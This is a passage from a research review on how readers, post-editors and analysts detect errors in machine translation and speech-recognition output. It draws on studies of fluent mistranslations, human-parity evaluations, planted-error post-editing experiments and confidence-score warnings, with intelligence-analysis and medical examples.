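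The first and last translations were correct. The other two contained errors, which differed by visitor group. One group saw damaged English, such as "I touched the white speakers hanging from the aol", which still pointed to the right photograph. The other two groups saw errors of meaning. For example, "Había varias pantallas chicas" means "There were several small screens", but the translation read "There were several girls in glasses". This did no harm in one of these groups, because the right photograph happened to show women in glasses, but in the other group a girl in glasses appeared in the wrong photograph.

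| Visitors' Spanish | Number | Rated damaged English lower | Rated wrong meanings lower | Chose worse when the error was misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 36 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Some | 353 | Yes | No | Yes |
| None | 63 | No | No | Yes |

"Yes" means a statistically significant difference from correct translations. The most worrying result is for people with some Spanish, who could have compared the two texts. They noticed bad English but missed the errors that led them to the wrong photograph. Visitors were about as sure of their choices whichever kind of translation they had read, so their confidence didn't reveal the errors either.

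Oddly, people with no Spanish did not give even the damaged English lower ratings, though native English speakers had noticed the damage when the researchers tested the material beforehand. Only 63 people with no Spanish took part, divided among three groups, so the experiment may have been too small to detect the effect. Museum visitors who volunteer for a language study may also read more carefully than most people.

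On a five-point scale, visitors' willingness to use the system again averaged 3.00 after harmless errors of meaning, 2.90 after misleading ones and 2.81 after damaged English. The gaps are small, but both lower averages differ significantly from the first. In the 2018 survey, a misleading translation had not measurably reduced trust in the system. One plausible explanation for the difference is that visitors who chose the wrong photograph found out at once, and people rate a system lower for a wrong meaning once they know it has led them to a wrong decision. An analyst who discards a message because of a mistranslation seldom finds out.

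### How often systems produce misleading text

Misleading translations were rare in the material used for the 2018 survey. Martindale and Carpuat looked through 43,911 translated news passages from a 2016 competition and found 434, or about 1%, that raters had scored high on fluency and low on adequacy.

Most of those systems predated the general switch to neural translation. When the subject is unfamiliar, a statistical system tends to produce broken English with many of the right words. A neural system chooses each word based on both the original and the English it has already produced, so if it cannot interpret much of the original, it may continue with fluent English unrelated to it. *Domain Robustness in Neural Machine Translation* (2019) found that, on unfamiliar subjects, statistical output mostly preserved the meaning but was not fluent, while neural output was mostly fluent but did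 not preserve the meaning.

In *Identifying Fluently Inadequate Output in Neural and Statistical Machine Translation* (2019), Martindale, Carpuat and colleagues estimated how common such errors are. They built 36 systems, half neural and half statistical, to translate TED talks from six languages. For each language and type of system, they trained one version on general material, one on TED talks and one on both. They then used software to find translations that looked like well-formed English but had little in common with the English original.

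The neural systems consistently produced more fluent mistranslations than the statistical ones, but these made up less than 2% of the output of even the worst system, a neural one that translated Chinese with only general training. Given a line about crows teaching their young, that system produced "i'm afraid i'm not going to have to go to bed". After further training on TED talks, it wrote that the parents "taught their children how to do it". Further training on the relevant subject generally reduced these errors.

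The low percentages depend on a very strict definition of inadequacy. The researchers set their threshold using pairs of unrelated sentences, so the software flagged only translations about as far from the right meaning as a sentence on another topic. It would have passed a translation that turned 40 pumps into 400. The graders in the analyst experiment used a broader definition and judged nearly half of the neural translations potentially misleading. An analyst can reasonably expect few purely invented sentences. Fluent sentences with one wrong detail are likely to be much more common, and they are harder to spot because the rest of the sentence is right.

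### Untrained raters and professionals

Microsoft researchers reported in *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (2018) that their neural system had matched human translators. They defined parity as the absence of a statistically significant difference between the scores for human and machine translations. This definition is weak because raters who cannot tell good translations from bad will also produce no significant difference. The raters were bilingual crowd workers who scored sentences one at a time.

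Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018), in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, showed professional translators the same human and machine translations and asked which better expressed the meaning of the Chinese original. On single sentences, the professionals chose the machine 50% of the time and the human 41%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. On whole articles, they chose the machine 37% of the time and the human 52%, a significant preference for the human.

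Readers can notice errors in a whole article that look harmless in a single sentence. *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human–Machine Parity in Language Translation* (Läubli, Castilho and colleagues, 2020) quotes a machine-translated news story about a festival in Hong Kong. The system called it the "Ullambana Cultural Festival" in one sentence and the "Python Cultural Festival" in the next. A reader who saw only the second sentence might picture an event about snakes, but anyone who read both would suspect a mistake, even without knowing Chinese. In a separate part of the 2018 experiment, translators saw only the English and chose the better text. They picked the machine translation 32% of the time for sentences and 22% for whole articles. Unlike an analyst, they had a human translation for comparison, but the result suggests that longer passages help an English-only reader notice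 errors.

Expertise matters too. In the 2020 work, two professional translators and three language-technology researchers, all of whom read Chinese, ranked translations of 299 sentences. The professionals ranked the human translation clearly above Microsoft's, while the researchers showed no significant preference. Five people are too few for a firm conclusion, but *Attaining the Unattainable?* (2018) reports the same tendency in a much larger project. Crowd workers there gave machine translations higher marks than professionals did in all 11 languages, and corrected very little when asked to edit them.

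*Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) provides the best comparison. Crowd workers and professional translators scored the same Chinese–English translations from 0 (nonsense) to 6 (perfect). People produced two of the ten sets of translations, and machine systems produced the other eight. The table shows both human sets and three of the machine sets.

| Translation | Crowd workers' score | Rank | Professionals' score | Rank |
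|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human A | 5.09 | 2 | 4.34 | 1 |
| Human B | 5.03 | 7 | 4.29 | 2 |
| VolcTrans | 5.04 | 5 | 4.03 | 3 |
| THUNLP | 5.11 | 1 | 3.98 | 7 |
| Online-B | 4.83 | 10 | 3.89 | 10 |

The crowd workers gave almost everything about 5 out of 6 and preferred a system the professionals ranked seventh. Freitag and colleagues think crowd workers favour literal translations because these are easy to rate. An English–German test supports this explanation. When linguists reworded a human translation as freely as they could, crowd workers ranked it fifth of ten, behind two of the machine systems, while professionals ranked it above all the machine systems.

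Freitag and colleagues then had another group of professionals mark and classify every error. About 77% of the major errors in the Chinese–English translations were accuracy errors and only 7% were fluency errors. For English–German, the shares were 83% and 5%. Fluency errors were common, but most were trivial. Someone who checks a translation only for fluency will therefore miss most of the serious errors.

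### Translations by language models

The earlier finding that machines had not reached parity with human translators no longer holds for the best systems. At the annual Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), organisers compare systems with human translations and group together those that raters cannot reliably separate. *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2024) placed the human translation in the top group for 7 of 11 language pairs. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) placed it there for only 6 of 15, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best system in 14 pairs. The objections to the 2018 claim do not apply to the 2025 results, because the raters were professionals who saw passages in the context of whole documents and the organisers deliberately picked harder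 texts. *REBEAL* (2026) likewise concludes that human reference translations are no longer the best available.

These systems still make errors. According to *In the Blind* (2026), annotators in the 2026 round marked 561,481 errors in the output of 48 systems and rated 49% of them major. That total includes weak systems as well as strong ones, and the test was hard. *North Small Translate* (2026), a report by the AI company Cohere, calls it significantly harder than an older test that the top systems have mostly "solved". Kocmi and colleagues found in 2025 that translation systems' weaknesses included non-standard writing and specialist terms, and that passages that were originally spoken were the hardest to translate. Intercepted messages and phone calls contain plenty of all three.

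It is also hard to say exactly where a modern translation goes wrong. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) cites results from 2025 on marking the exact characters that are wrong. Human annotators scored 47%, where 100% is a perfect match with the reference markings, and the best software scored between 9% and 13%.

Nobody seems to have repeated the believability study on language-model translations, and the 2021 results give little basis for predicting what it would find. The Arabic system was the best of the three and had the highest share of believable errors, at 26%, but the Korean system was the worst and had the second-highest share. Still, if a system almost always produces natural English, readers will rarely be able to spot its errors by noticing bad English.

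In an invented example, an older system mistranslates 20% of messages and readers believe 22% of the mistranslations, so they catch 78% of the errors and are misled by 4.4% of all messages. A newer system mistranslates 4% of messages, but readers believe 75% of the mistranslations, so they catch only 25% of the errors and are misled by 3% of all messages. The agency is better off with the newer system, but most of the improvement in what readers accept comes from the software.

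## What professional translators miss when they correct machine output

A language analyst who receives the message about the pumps can see both the Persian, which has 40, and the machine's English, which has 400. If 400 still ends up in the official translation, the reason cannot be a lack of Persian. Many professional translators post-edit for a living, and experiments on them show how many errors reviewers miss even when they can read both texts.

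### How editors work and how researchers check them

The editor typically sees the original and the machine's draft in two columns, divided into segments of about a sentence. For each segment, the editor reads both versions and corrects the draft if its meaning differs from the original's. An error can survive because the editor reads only the draft, or reads both and overlooks the difference. Editors also choose to leave some odd phrases they notice, and some of their corrections are wrong. In some organisations, a reviser then checks the edited text.

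Researchers have two main ways of counting the errors that translators miss. One is to plant errors in the machine's draft, for example by deleting a "not", and check how many the translators correct. This makes the catch rate easy to calculate, but it covers only a few errors that the researchers chose. The other is to have experts mark every error in the draft and again in the edited text. This covers the errors the translation software actually makes, although experts disagree about what counts as an error. Logs of keystrokes and timings can also show how much an editor changed, but not whether the changes were right.

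### The QE4PE experiment

*QE4PE* (Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) used all three methods in an experiment with 42 professional translators, half working from English into Italian and half into Dutch. Twenty-four edited the texts, six others had corrected them beforehand, and the remaining twelve graded a sample of the results.

The editors corrected translations of 51 documents, about 6,800 words of medical abstracts and social media posts, produced by NLLB, the free system that Martindale and Carpuat also used. The researchers tested whether highlighting probable errors helped. They sorted the editors by speed in a trial task, then assigned one fast, one average and one slow editor from each language to each of four conditions.

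The first group saw no highlights. The second saw highlights wherever at least two of the three previous editors had changed the text. The third saw highlights from XCOMET, a quality estimation program trained on errors that people had marked. For the fourth, the researchers ran the translation model repeatedly with random parts of it switched off and highlighted the words whose probability varied most, which they took as a sign that the model was uncertain.

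They also planted the same 13 serious errors in both languages. In the translation of one medical abstract, they changed a finding of no significant differences between groups to one of significant differences. In another text, they changed "alkaline phosphatase" to "protein kinase", a different enzyme. The table shows the share of editors who fixed each error, with six editors in each condition.

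| Planted error | No highlights | Earlier corrections | Model's uncertainty | Trained program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong acronym (four errors) | 4% | 46% | 38% | 29% |
| Two numbers swapped | 17% | 50% | 33% | 67% |
| Negation removed | 50% | 33% | 33% | 50% |
| Wrong name | 50% | 83% | 67% | 83% |
| Name translated literally | 50% | 50% | 83% | 67% |
| Wrong number | 67% | 83% | 83% | 83% |
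| Verb turned into its opposite | 67% | 83% | 67% | 83% |
| Wrong term | 67% | 50% | 83% | 83% |
| Title translated literally | 83% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Words added | 100% | 100% | 83% | 50% |
| All 13 errors | 44% | 63% | 60% | 60% |

Without highlights, professionals who could read both languages left more than half of the planted errors in place. Some of these errors would do great damage in an intelligence report. Across all four conditions, only 10 of the 24 editors restored the missing negation and only 10 corrected the swapped numbers, while 19 fixed the plainly wrong number.

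Highlights raised the overall rate by 16 to 19 percentage points, but the four acronyms accounted for at least half of that gain in two of the three highlighted conditions and nearly half in the third. Three of the four acronyms were in the same document. On the other nine errors, the rate rose from 61% to between 70% and 74%. One of the acronyms was not highlighted for any editor in the "earlier corrections" group, yet more than half of them fixed it, while nobody who worked without highlights did. Nearby highlights may have made them read the sentence more carefully, or the group may have happened to include people who check acronyms.

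The uncertainty method highlighted all 13 errors in both languages, but editors left 40% of them unfixed. It also highlighted a lot of other text, 16% of the Italian and 20% of the Dutch. Editors changed only a quarter of the highlighted Italian and a fifth of the highlighted Dutch, so the highlights on serious errors were mixed in with many on phrases they saw no reason to change.

The highlights based on unaided professionals' earlier corrections covered 11 of the 13 planted errors in Dutch but only five in Italian. If those professionals worked on the text after the errors were planted, as the order of the steps implies, at least two of the three Italian editors missed each of the other eight. They were using their own preferred software, so an unfamiliar screen cannot explain the misses.

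Editors also tended to miss the same errors, which matters to an agency that relies on double-checking. Two editors picked at random from the six who worked without highlights would both have missed about 40% of the 13 errors, and all six missed three of them (23%). If each editor had missed 56% of the errors independently, those figures would have been about 32% and 3%.

The percentages are rough because the experiment had only six editors and 13 errors, so one editor's decision changes the figure for a single error by 17 points. The experiment provides good evidence that professionals miss many serious errors, but much weaker evidence about which kinds they miss most.

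### Different habits in Italian and Dutch

Italian editors without highlights changed 5% of the text, while those with highlights changed 12% to 16%. In Dutch, editors with highlights changed less of the text than those without, at 9% to 11% compared with 14%.

Sarti and colleagues tested whether the highlights marked real problems or simply prompted people to change things by checking how often editors without highlights changed the same passages. In Italian, those editors changed 11% to 18% of the passages, depending on the type of highlight, compared with 25% to 37% among editors who saw the highlights. About half of the editing in highlighted passages was therefore probably a response to the highlighting itself. The highlights were still better than chance, since the editors without them changed only 6% of passages picked at random.

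Dutch editors changed the highlighted passages about as often whether or not they could see the highlights. But in the rest of the text, editors who could see highlights changed 6% to 8%, compared with 11% to 12% for editors who couldn't. This pattern would be worrying if it held up, because a reviewer who treats unmarked text as safe will miss whatever the software failed to mark.

Sarti and colleagues describe the contrast between the languages as consistent across editors and suggest that culture may play a part, but their breakdown by speed points to one unusual Dutch editor. This editor, who worked at average speed without highlights, changed 19% of the medical text and 32% of the social media text. The other two Dutch editors without highlights changed about 9% overall, much the same as their colleagues with highlights. The Italian pattern is more reliable because it appears at all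 three speeds.

Most editors said that the highlights had not influenced their editing or helped them find errors they would otherwise have missed. One complaint was that they were "more of an eye distraction, as they often weren't actual mistakes". The highlights evidently did influence the editing, at least in Italian. The editors had more reason to doubt that the highlights were useful, since no type made editing consistently faster. Two-thirds of the editors were slower on medical texts with highlights than in their own later work without them, some taking twice as long, while two-thirds were faster on social media posts.

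### The errors the system made itself

The graders also marked the errors in 148 segments, both in NLLB's draft and in every edited version. The next table gives the average number of major errors, including any that the editors introduced.

| Language | Draft | No highlights | Earlier corrections | Model's uncertainty | Trained program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 55 | 19 | 6 | 42 | 28 |
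| Dutch | 39 | 24 | 32 | 18 | 30 |

The benefit highlights seemed to have for planted errors is hard to find among ordinary errors. With both languages combined, editors without highlights left 43 major errors, and those with either kind of automatic highlight left about 60. Three editors per group are too few to conclude that automatic highlights do harm, and graders may have differed in strictness, but this evidence gives an agency no reason to expect highlights to reduce ordinary errors.

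Editors working without highlights fixed major mistranslations less reliably than other major errors. They reduced mistranslations by 39%, from 46 to 28, and all other major errors, such as bad grammar and unreadable sentences, by 69%, from 48 to 15. Readers who know only English notice clumsy wording far more readily than wrong meanings, and professionals who can see the original seem to share that weakness to some degree.

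### A second test, with language-model drafts

van Tellingen, Ranka and colleagues (2026), in *Smarter edits?*, ran a similar experiment on drafts by xTower, a fairly small language model built for translation. Eight professional translators each edited eight English–Dutch texts of about 200 words, with two planted errors in every text. The errors were negations, serious mistranslations and serious omissions.

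The translators fixed 62.5% of the planted errors without help, 90.6% with either of two kinds of highlight, and 84.4% with highlights that also offered a correction. Each percentage is based on only 32 chances to fix an error, so the difference between 90.6% and 84.4% is two errors.

These results are much better than those of the Italian and Dutch experiment, but the highlights were also better than software alone could have made them. The two programs flagged only 11 and 10 of the 16 planted errors, and the researchers highlighted the rest by hand. If a program flagged 11 of 16 errors, and editors fixed 90.6% of those and the others at the unaided rate of 62.5%, they would fix about 82% overall. That figure would be lower if highlights make people less careful with unmarked text.

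The texts were also short. It is easier to stay alert for two errors in 200 words than for 13 in 6,800, and a translator who has just found one planted negation may start looking for others. The translators again underrated the highlights, with five of the eight saying they had made no difference to spotting errors. Overall quality and speed were no better with highlights, so these measures alone would not have shown the improvement on serious errors.

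### Subject experts and translators

An editor may miss a wrong acronym because they don't know the subject well enough, rather than because they are careless. Minder, Mestivier and Kübler (2026), in *Machine Translation and Post-Editing*, compared 16 researchers in natural language processing, the branch of computing that deals with human language, with four people from translation and linguistics. Both groups edited French machine translations of English research abstracts in the researchers' field. Three neural systems produced the translations.

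On the 24 abstracts that both groups edited, the subject experts left 19% of machine errors untouched (68 of 353), while the translators left 37% (131 of 358). The experts introduced slightly more new errors (33 against 26), but their final texts contained fewer errors in total (131 against 190).

The translators also made far fewer edits, about 7 to 11 per 100 words depending on the system, compared with 14 to 24 for the experts. Minder and colleagues suggest that translators learn to make only necessary changes when they post-edit, and that these translators may not have known the field well enough to recognise a wrong term. The group of four was too small to represent the profession, and it included students and teachers. The experts had a further advantage because the researchers encouraged them to edit their own papers, and an author knows what the original was supposed to mean.

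No analyst has that advantage with an intercepted message. The result still suggests that a linguist who knows nothing about pumps should show the translation to somebody who does. An expert on pumps should likewise show it to a linguist, because the experts' remaining errors were more often errors of content, such as omissions, while the translators' were more often errors of language and terminology.

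### Students editing ChatGPT's translations

Better drafts may be harder to correct. *The impact of Google Neural Machine Translation on Post-editing by student translators* compared students who edited Google's neural output with students who had edited its older statistical output in 2014. The students who edited neural output produced final texts with fewer errors, but they corrected a smaller share of the errors in the machine's draft.

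Scourneau and De Faria Pires (2026), in *BlAInded by Fluency*, tested the effect of fluency more directly, with two drafts from the same model. In September 2025, they asked GPT-5, then a leading model, to translate a British newspaper editorial into French. One prompt asked only for a translation. The other also asked for varied wording and natural French, and produced a more idiomatic, less literal draft. Twelve master's students in translation then edited the drafts, six working on each.

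Students who had the plainer draft left 49.2% of its errors untouched and properly fixed 30.6%. Those who had the idiomatic draft left 70.8% of its errors untouched and properly fixed only 15.2%. Although the idiomatic draft had fewer errors to begin with (24 against 31), the average student left about 17 untouched in it, compared with 15 in the plainer one. The idiomatic draft omitted "European" from a phrase about horrified European populations, and three of the six students did not put it back.

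Six students per draft is a small sample, one group may have been more careful, and the annotators thought some errors in the idiomatic draft were more serious. Even so, the comparison fits the results from readers who could see only the English. Editors have fewer reasons to check the original when the draft is fluent.

Editors can also add errors of their own. In *Meaning-Making Process and Error Dynamics in ChatGPT-Mediated Translation* (Mihalache and Varela Salinas, 2026), 20 undergraduates edited ChatGPT's Spanish translations of a short German news item about inflation. Of 67 machine errors, the students corrected 37, left 23 and replaced 7 with different errors. They also introduced 28 errors into text that had been correct, so the total fell only from 67 to 58. The students' German was weak. The figures describe only 12 of them, because the researchers recorded no errors or changes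 of any kind for the other eight.

The following table compares the share of machine errors that editors fixed without highlights.

| Experiment | Editors | Draft | Errors fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarti and colleagues | 6 professionals | Neural system | 44% of planted errors |
| van Tellingen and colleagues | 8 professionals | Small language model | 62.5% of planted errors |
| Minder and colleagues | 16 subject experts | Three neural systems | 72% |
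| Minder and colleagues | 4 translators and linguists | Three neural systems | 54% |
| Mihalache and Varela Salinas | 20 students | ChatGPT | 55% |
| Scourneau and De Faria Pires | 6 students | GPT-5, plain | 31% |
| Scourneau and De Faria Pires | 6 students | GPT-5, idiomatic | 15% |

The table can't be used to rank the groups, because the planted errors were all serious, while the other rows include small faults that an editor might reasonably leave alone. But unaided editors fixed fewer than three-quarters of the errors in every experiment. The professionals all worked on drafts from systems weaker than today's best, and the low figures for GPT-5 come from students, so it is still unknown how many of a leading language model's errors an experienced translator would catch.

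### Anchoring on the machine's draft

Anchoring is the tendency of a final judgment to stay close to its starting point, which in post-editing is the machine's wording. *Post-editese* (2019) compared edited machine translations with translations people wrote from scratch. The edited texts had a less varied vocabulary and a smaller share of content words. Editors had improved the drafts, but traces of the machine's wording remained.

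The more idiomatic of the two GPT-5 drafts had a richer vocabulary, and so did the texts that students produced by editing it. The drafts also differed in sentence structure, but those differences were no longer significant after editing, so the students seem to have kept more of the machine's wording than its grammar.

Keeping the machine's wording does no harm if the wording is right. But an editor who starts from a draft may miss errors because they tend to ask whether the draft is acceptable, while a translator who starts from the original has to work out what it means. Hardly anyone translating "alkaline phosphatase" from scratch would write "protein kinase", yet two of the six professionals without highlights left that error in.

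Some editors barely look at the original. Scourneau and De Faria Pires cite a 2022 study by Volkart and colleagues in which students left about half of the machine's errors uncorrected. Unless they had to read the original first, the students edited almost as if they had only the translation. To guard against this, an agency could have the language analyst read the Persian and note the numbers, names and negations before seeing the English. This procedure would be easy to test on professionals.

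Editors may notice a problem in a sentence but fix only part of it. Vardaro, Schaeffer and Hansen-Schirra (2019), in *Translation Quality and Effort Prediction in Professional Machine Translation Post-Editing*, studied English–German translations at the European Commission. When a post-editor had corrected a mistranslation, a term or a point of style, the reviser was likely to correct the same type of error in the same sentence. Sentences that an editor has already corrected are therefore a good place for a second reader to look for errors.

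### The case for post-editing

Edited translations still contain errors, but they are much better than raw ones. In the Italian and Dutch experiment, quality rose in all four conditions. Graders scored segments from 0 to 100, and in most groups of segments the typical gain was close to the largest possible. Faster editors improved the drafts as much as slower ones, so rushing was probably not the only reason editors missed errors.

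Gains were similar in other experiments. The eight Dutch translators raised the average score of news texts from 66 to 84 and of medical texts from 71 to 87, according to a single grader. On the French abstracts, the score rose from 62 to 87 when subject experts made the corrections and from 62 to 78 when translators did.

These averages are compatible with the poor results on planted errors. A wrong number ruins only one sentence, so it barely affects the average score of a long document, but a commander may act on that sentence alone. An agency that judges its language analysts by overall quality could therefore have excellent scores and still send out reports with serious errors.

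Post-editing may also produce better texts than translating from scratch. In *A longitudinal investigation of translation trainees' translation and post-editing competence development I*, Lesznyák (2026) found that trainees who post-edited made fewer accuracy and fluency errors than trainees who worked without a draft. But trainees have the most to gain from a good draft, and a lower total can hide a change in the kind of error. When a message depends on one figure, an agency would need to know how often experienced translators get figures wrong when translating from scratch, which none of these experiments measured.

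## Speech transcripts, confidence scores and error warnings

If the Iranian engineer had phoned about the pumps instead of texting, the agency would need a speech recogniser to turn the recording into written Persian and a translation system to turn the Persian into English. US intelligence staff could already get foreign news broadcasts transcribed and translated this way in 2008, according to a leaked document quoted by The Intercept (2015). Suppose the engineer says "forty" and the recogniser writes "fourteen". The translation system will translate "fourteen" correctly, so an analyst who compares the English with the Persian transcript will find no error unless they also listen to the recording.

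### How speech becomes text, and what goes wrong

Agencies wanted speech recognition for searching at least as much as for reading. The NSA's *For Media Mining, the Future Is Now! (conclusion)* (2006), an article in the agency's internal newsletter, described a plan to index all incoming voice traffic and rank it by likely value, so that one analyst could sort through millions of recorded segments a day. Commercial products covered too few languages, so the agency was building its own system for more than 90. Another newsletter article, *Finding Nuggets — Quickly — in a Heap of Voice Collection* (2011), reported that analysts were searching Spanish calls by keyword, but that the tools for Afghanistan would need many months to catch up. According to the article, nobody knew how many wrongdoers the agency had overlooked in material it could not scan. Keyword search can also miss a call if the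 recogniser gets the keyword wrong.

Speech recognisers make three kinds of error. A substitution replaces the right word with another, a deletion leaves a word out, and an insertion adds a word that nobody said. The word error rate is the number of these errors divided by the number of words spoken. A recogniser outputs real words, so its mistakes don't look like typing errors, and nothing in the transcript marks a missing word. According to *Contextual Pictograms for Repairing Multilingual ASR Errors* (2026), large recognisers can also invent fluent phrases, error rates differ between groups of speakers, and speech that switches between languages remains hard to transcribe.

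*Evaluating ASR Confidence Scores for Automated Error Detection in User-Assisted Correction Interfaces* (Kuhn, Kersken and Zimmermann, 2025) reports tests of nine speech recognisers on 90 three-minute English recordings. The recognisers' word error rates ranged from 5% to 24%. The recordings averaged 466 words, so the best system made about 23 errors per recording and the worst about 112. The sound quality was fairly good, so intercepted phone calls would probably produce more errors.

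### What a confidence score measures

A confidence score is a number between 0 and 1 that a speech recogniser gives each word. Ideally it equals the probability that the word is right. Some older systems kept a set of competing words for each stretch of sound. If such a system gave "forty" a probability of 0.6, "fourteen" 0.3 and no word at all 0.1, it printed "forty" with a score of 0.6.

Most current recognisers are neural networks that produce the text directly, and the confidence score often comes from the probability the network assigned to the output it chose. These probabilities tend to be too high. Developers can rescale the scores, but this does not reliably correct them for speech unlike the training material. Research reviewed by Kuhn and colleagues also suggests that the scores become less reliable as the transcript gets worse, which is when reviewers most need them.

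The software turns scores into warnings by flagging every word that scores below a threshold. In an invented example, the engineer says "forty pumps, tell Bahmanyar", and the recogniser writes "fourteen pumps, tell Bahmanyar". It gives "fourteen" a score of 0.95, because the number sounds about right and fits the sentence, and "Bahmanyar" only 0.45, because the surname is rare. With a threshold of 0.7, the software flags the correct name but not the wrong number.

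The next table applies three thresholds to an invented transcript of 1,000 words, 80 of which are wrong.

| Flag words scoring below | Words flagged | Flagged and wrong | Flagged but right | Wrong but not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 35 | 20 | 15 | 60 |
| 0.7 | 80 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 0.9 | 175 | 55 | 120 | 25 |

The lowest threshold misses three-quarters of the errors, and the highest flags more than twice as many correctly transcribed words as errors. At 0.7, only 40 of the 920 correct words (about 4%) are flagged, but they make up half of all flags because correct words are so much more common than errors.

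The middle row is close to what Kuhn and colleagues found with real recognisers. They flagged words using the best confidence threshold for each transcript, which they could identify only because they had the correct text. Even so, only 41% to 55% of the flagged words were wrong, depending on the recogniser, and the flags covered 36% to 64% of the errors. These figures leave out deletions, because a missing word has no confidence score. The published averages imply that deletions made up roughly a sixth of all errors, so a typical recogniser's flags covered little more than 40% of its errors.

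### Whether flags help people correct transcripts

*On the Benefits of Confidence Visualization in Speech Recognition* (Vertanen and Kristensson, 2008) tested whether underlining doubtful words in a transcript helps people find errors. Sixteen people dictated short paragraphs and then clicked on every error they could find in the transcript. For half of the paragraphs, the software underlined doubtful words in red. People found 84% of the errors with underlining and 81% without, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

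The average combined two opposite effects. The catch rate rose from 81% to 92% for errors with scores low enough to be visibly underlined, but fell from 82% to 71% for errors with higher scores. The fall was not quite statistically significant, but it is what one would expect if people stopped checking words without an underline.

If both effects are real, underlining gains 11 percentage points on marked errors and loses 11 on unmarked ones. When the software marks a share *f* of the errors, then

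change in catch rate = 11*f* − 11(1 − *f*)

This is positive only if *f* is more than half. The estimate is rough, but it suggests that the recognisers tested in 2025 are close to the point where flags do as much harm as good.

Kuhn and colleagues found no benefit from flags in a test with 36 native German speakers. Each person corrected three transcripts: one without flags, one with about 4% of the words flagged, and one with 13% to 21% flagged. On average they removed 47%, 48% and 45% of the errors respectively. Participants liked the heavier flagging least. Of the 16 who commented on the flags, ten found them irritating and seven had come to ignore them.

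The recording played once, without pauses, and people corrected errors as they listened. The experiment therefore shows that flags did not help people correct more errors in a fixed time. An analyst can usually stop and replay a doubtful phrase, so flags might save time by showing where to listen. Kuhn and colleagues doubt this but did not test it.

Better flags may need evidence other than the recogniser's own score. *Pisets* (2026) describes a transcription system for lectures and interviews that can compare the output of two recognisers, or of one recogniser run on both the original recording and a stretched copy, and flag the words that differ. As with second translations, this can reveal only the errors that the two versions do not share. *Pisets* also suggests leaving very uncertain phrases untranscribed, since a wrong transcript could mislead a program that summarises it or damage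 somebody's reputation.

### ConFides, a tool for intelligence analysts

*ConFides* (2024) describes a program for displaying confidence scores, which researchers developed with intelligence analysts and the Laboratory for Analytic Sciences, a research centre at North Carolina State University. They based its design on an interview with one Defense Department language specialist and held fortnightly meetings throughout 2023. They wanted to make automatic transcripts easier for analysts to use, because existing tools showed confidence poorly. Analysts needed the scores both to explore transcripts and to correct them.

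The program takes its word scores from Amazon's speech recogniser. Its designers presented the interface at a visualisation conference as *Confides* (2024). It shows each line of the transcript as a small rectangle, whose width represents the line's length and whose opacity represents its average confidence. Each word in the transcript has an underline whose opacity represents that word's score. Analysts can edit the text directly, and when they search for a term, a branching diagram shows which words most often come before or after it.

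The designers demonstrated the program on recordings of President Nixon's conversations but did not test it on users. In these recordings, the recogniser had transcribed "pandas" as "pan" or "panther". A search for "pandas" would miss those passages, but a faint or dark patch in the overview might prompt an analyst to listen to them. This benefit is plausible, but a demonstration cannot show how often analysts would find such errors, or how many errors with high confidence scores they would miss. The underlining is also similar to the kind that produced no overall gain in 2008.

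NC State's *How can A.I. Transform Voice Language Analysis?* (2024) describes design students' work with the same laboratory on prototypes for a scanner, a translator and a quality-control reviewer. According to the project's description, speech recognition has given language analysts new ways to search but also more tasks.

### Errors heard rather than read

Warnings can also be audible. In *Using Confidence Scores to Improve Eyes-free Detection of Speech Recognition Errors* (Nowrin and Vertanen, 2025), 48 native English speakers each recorded 40 sentences. Google's recogniser transcribed each sentence, and a synthetic voice read the transcript back once. The participants then said whether the transcript matched the sentence they had been given and, if not, where the errors were.

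| How the voice read the transcript | Sentences judged correctly | Average time per sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Normal speed | 80% | 4.5 seconds |
| Slow | 76% | 5.4 seconds |
| Slow only if the recogniser was uncertain | 85% | 4.9 seconds |
| Normal speed, after a beep if the recogniser was uncertain | 79% | 5.4 seconds |

The difference between slowing the uncertain sentences and slowing everything was statistically significant, but the five-point gain over normal speed was not, so the experiment doesn't establish that the warning was better than no warning. The beep relied on the same confidence scores as the selective slowing, but it didn't help listeners find the error, whereas slower speech gave them more time to hear each word.

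Noticing that something was wrong was much easier than finding the error. Across all four conditions, people located 49% of the errors. They found 62% of deletions and 49% of substitutions, but 2% of insertions. They were checking their own sentences and could see the correct wording on the screen when they marked the errors. Even so, 94% agreed that errors were easy to identify at normal speed. A smaller share said the same of selective slowing, although they did best with it.

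### Quality labels and back-translation for physicians

Translation software can also come with warnings, which matter most to people who know only one of the two languages. In *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation*, Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues (2023) gave 28 sentences from emergency-department discharge instructions, with Google's Chinese translations, to 65 physicians who knew no Chinese. The physicians decided whether to give each translation to a patient, first without help and then again with one of two aids.

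Thirty physicians saw a label from quality estimation software, which predicts how good a translation is without using a reference translation. The three possible labels were for translations that were consistent with the original, kept most of its meaning or kept only some of it. The other 35 physicians saw a back-translation, which Google Translate produced by translating the Chinese back into English.

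The main measure of accuracy gave more weight to decisions made with more confidence, so a confident mistake lowered the score more than a hesitant one. A physician who was always right and fully confident would score 100. The quality labels raised the average score from 11.2 to 19.6. Back-translation left it almost unchanged, at 8.6 compared with 7.9.

Physicians with quality labels, however, over-relied on the translations more than those with back-translations. Bilingual physicians had judged nine of the translations to pose at least a moderate risk of harm. For six of these, the published figures imply that physicians with quality labels would have given the patient the translation 54% of the time, compared with 13% for those with back-translations. The labels did more to help physicians accept good translations, which offset many of these failures in the overall score.

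The labels were sometimes wrong and also too vague. The software rated two of the nine harmful translations as consistent with the original. It gave the middle label, "retains most of the meaning", to both high-risk translations. One of these concerned the doses of two antibiotics, and only 53% of the physicians with labels withheld it, against 94% of those with back-translations. Physicians could not tell from the label whether the missing part was a pleasantry or a dose. The one life-threatening translation received the lowest label, and 80% of the physicians who saw that label withheld the translation.

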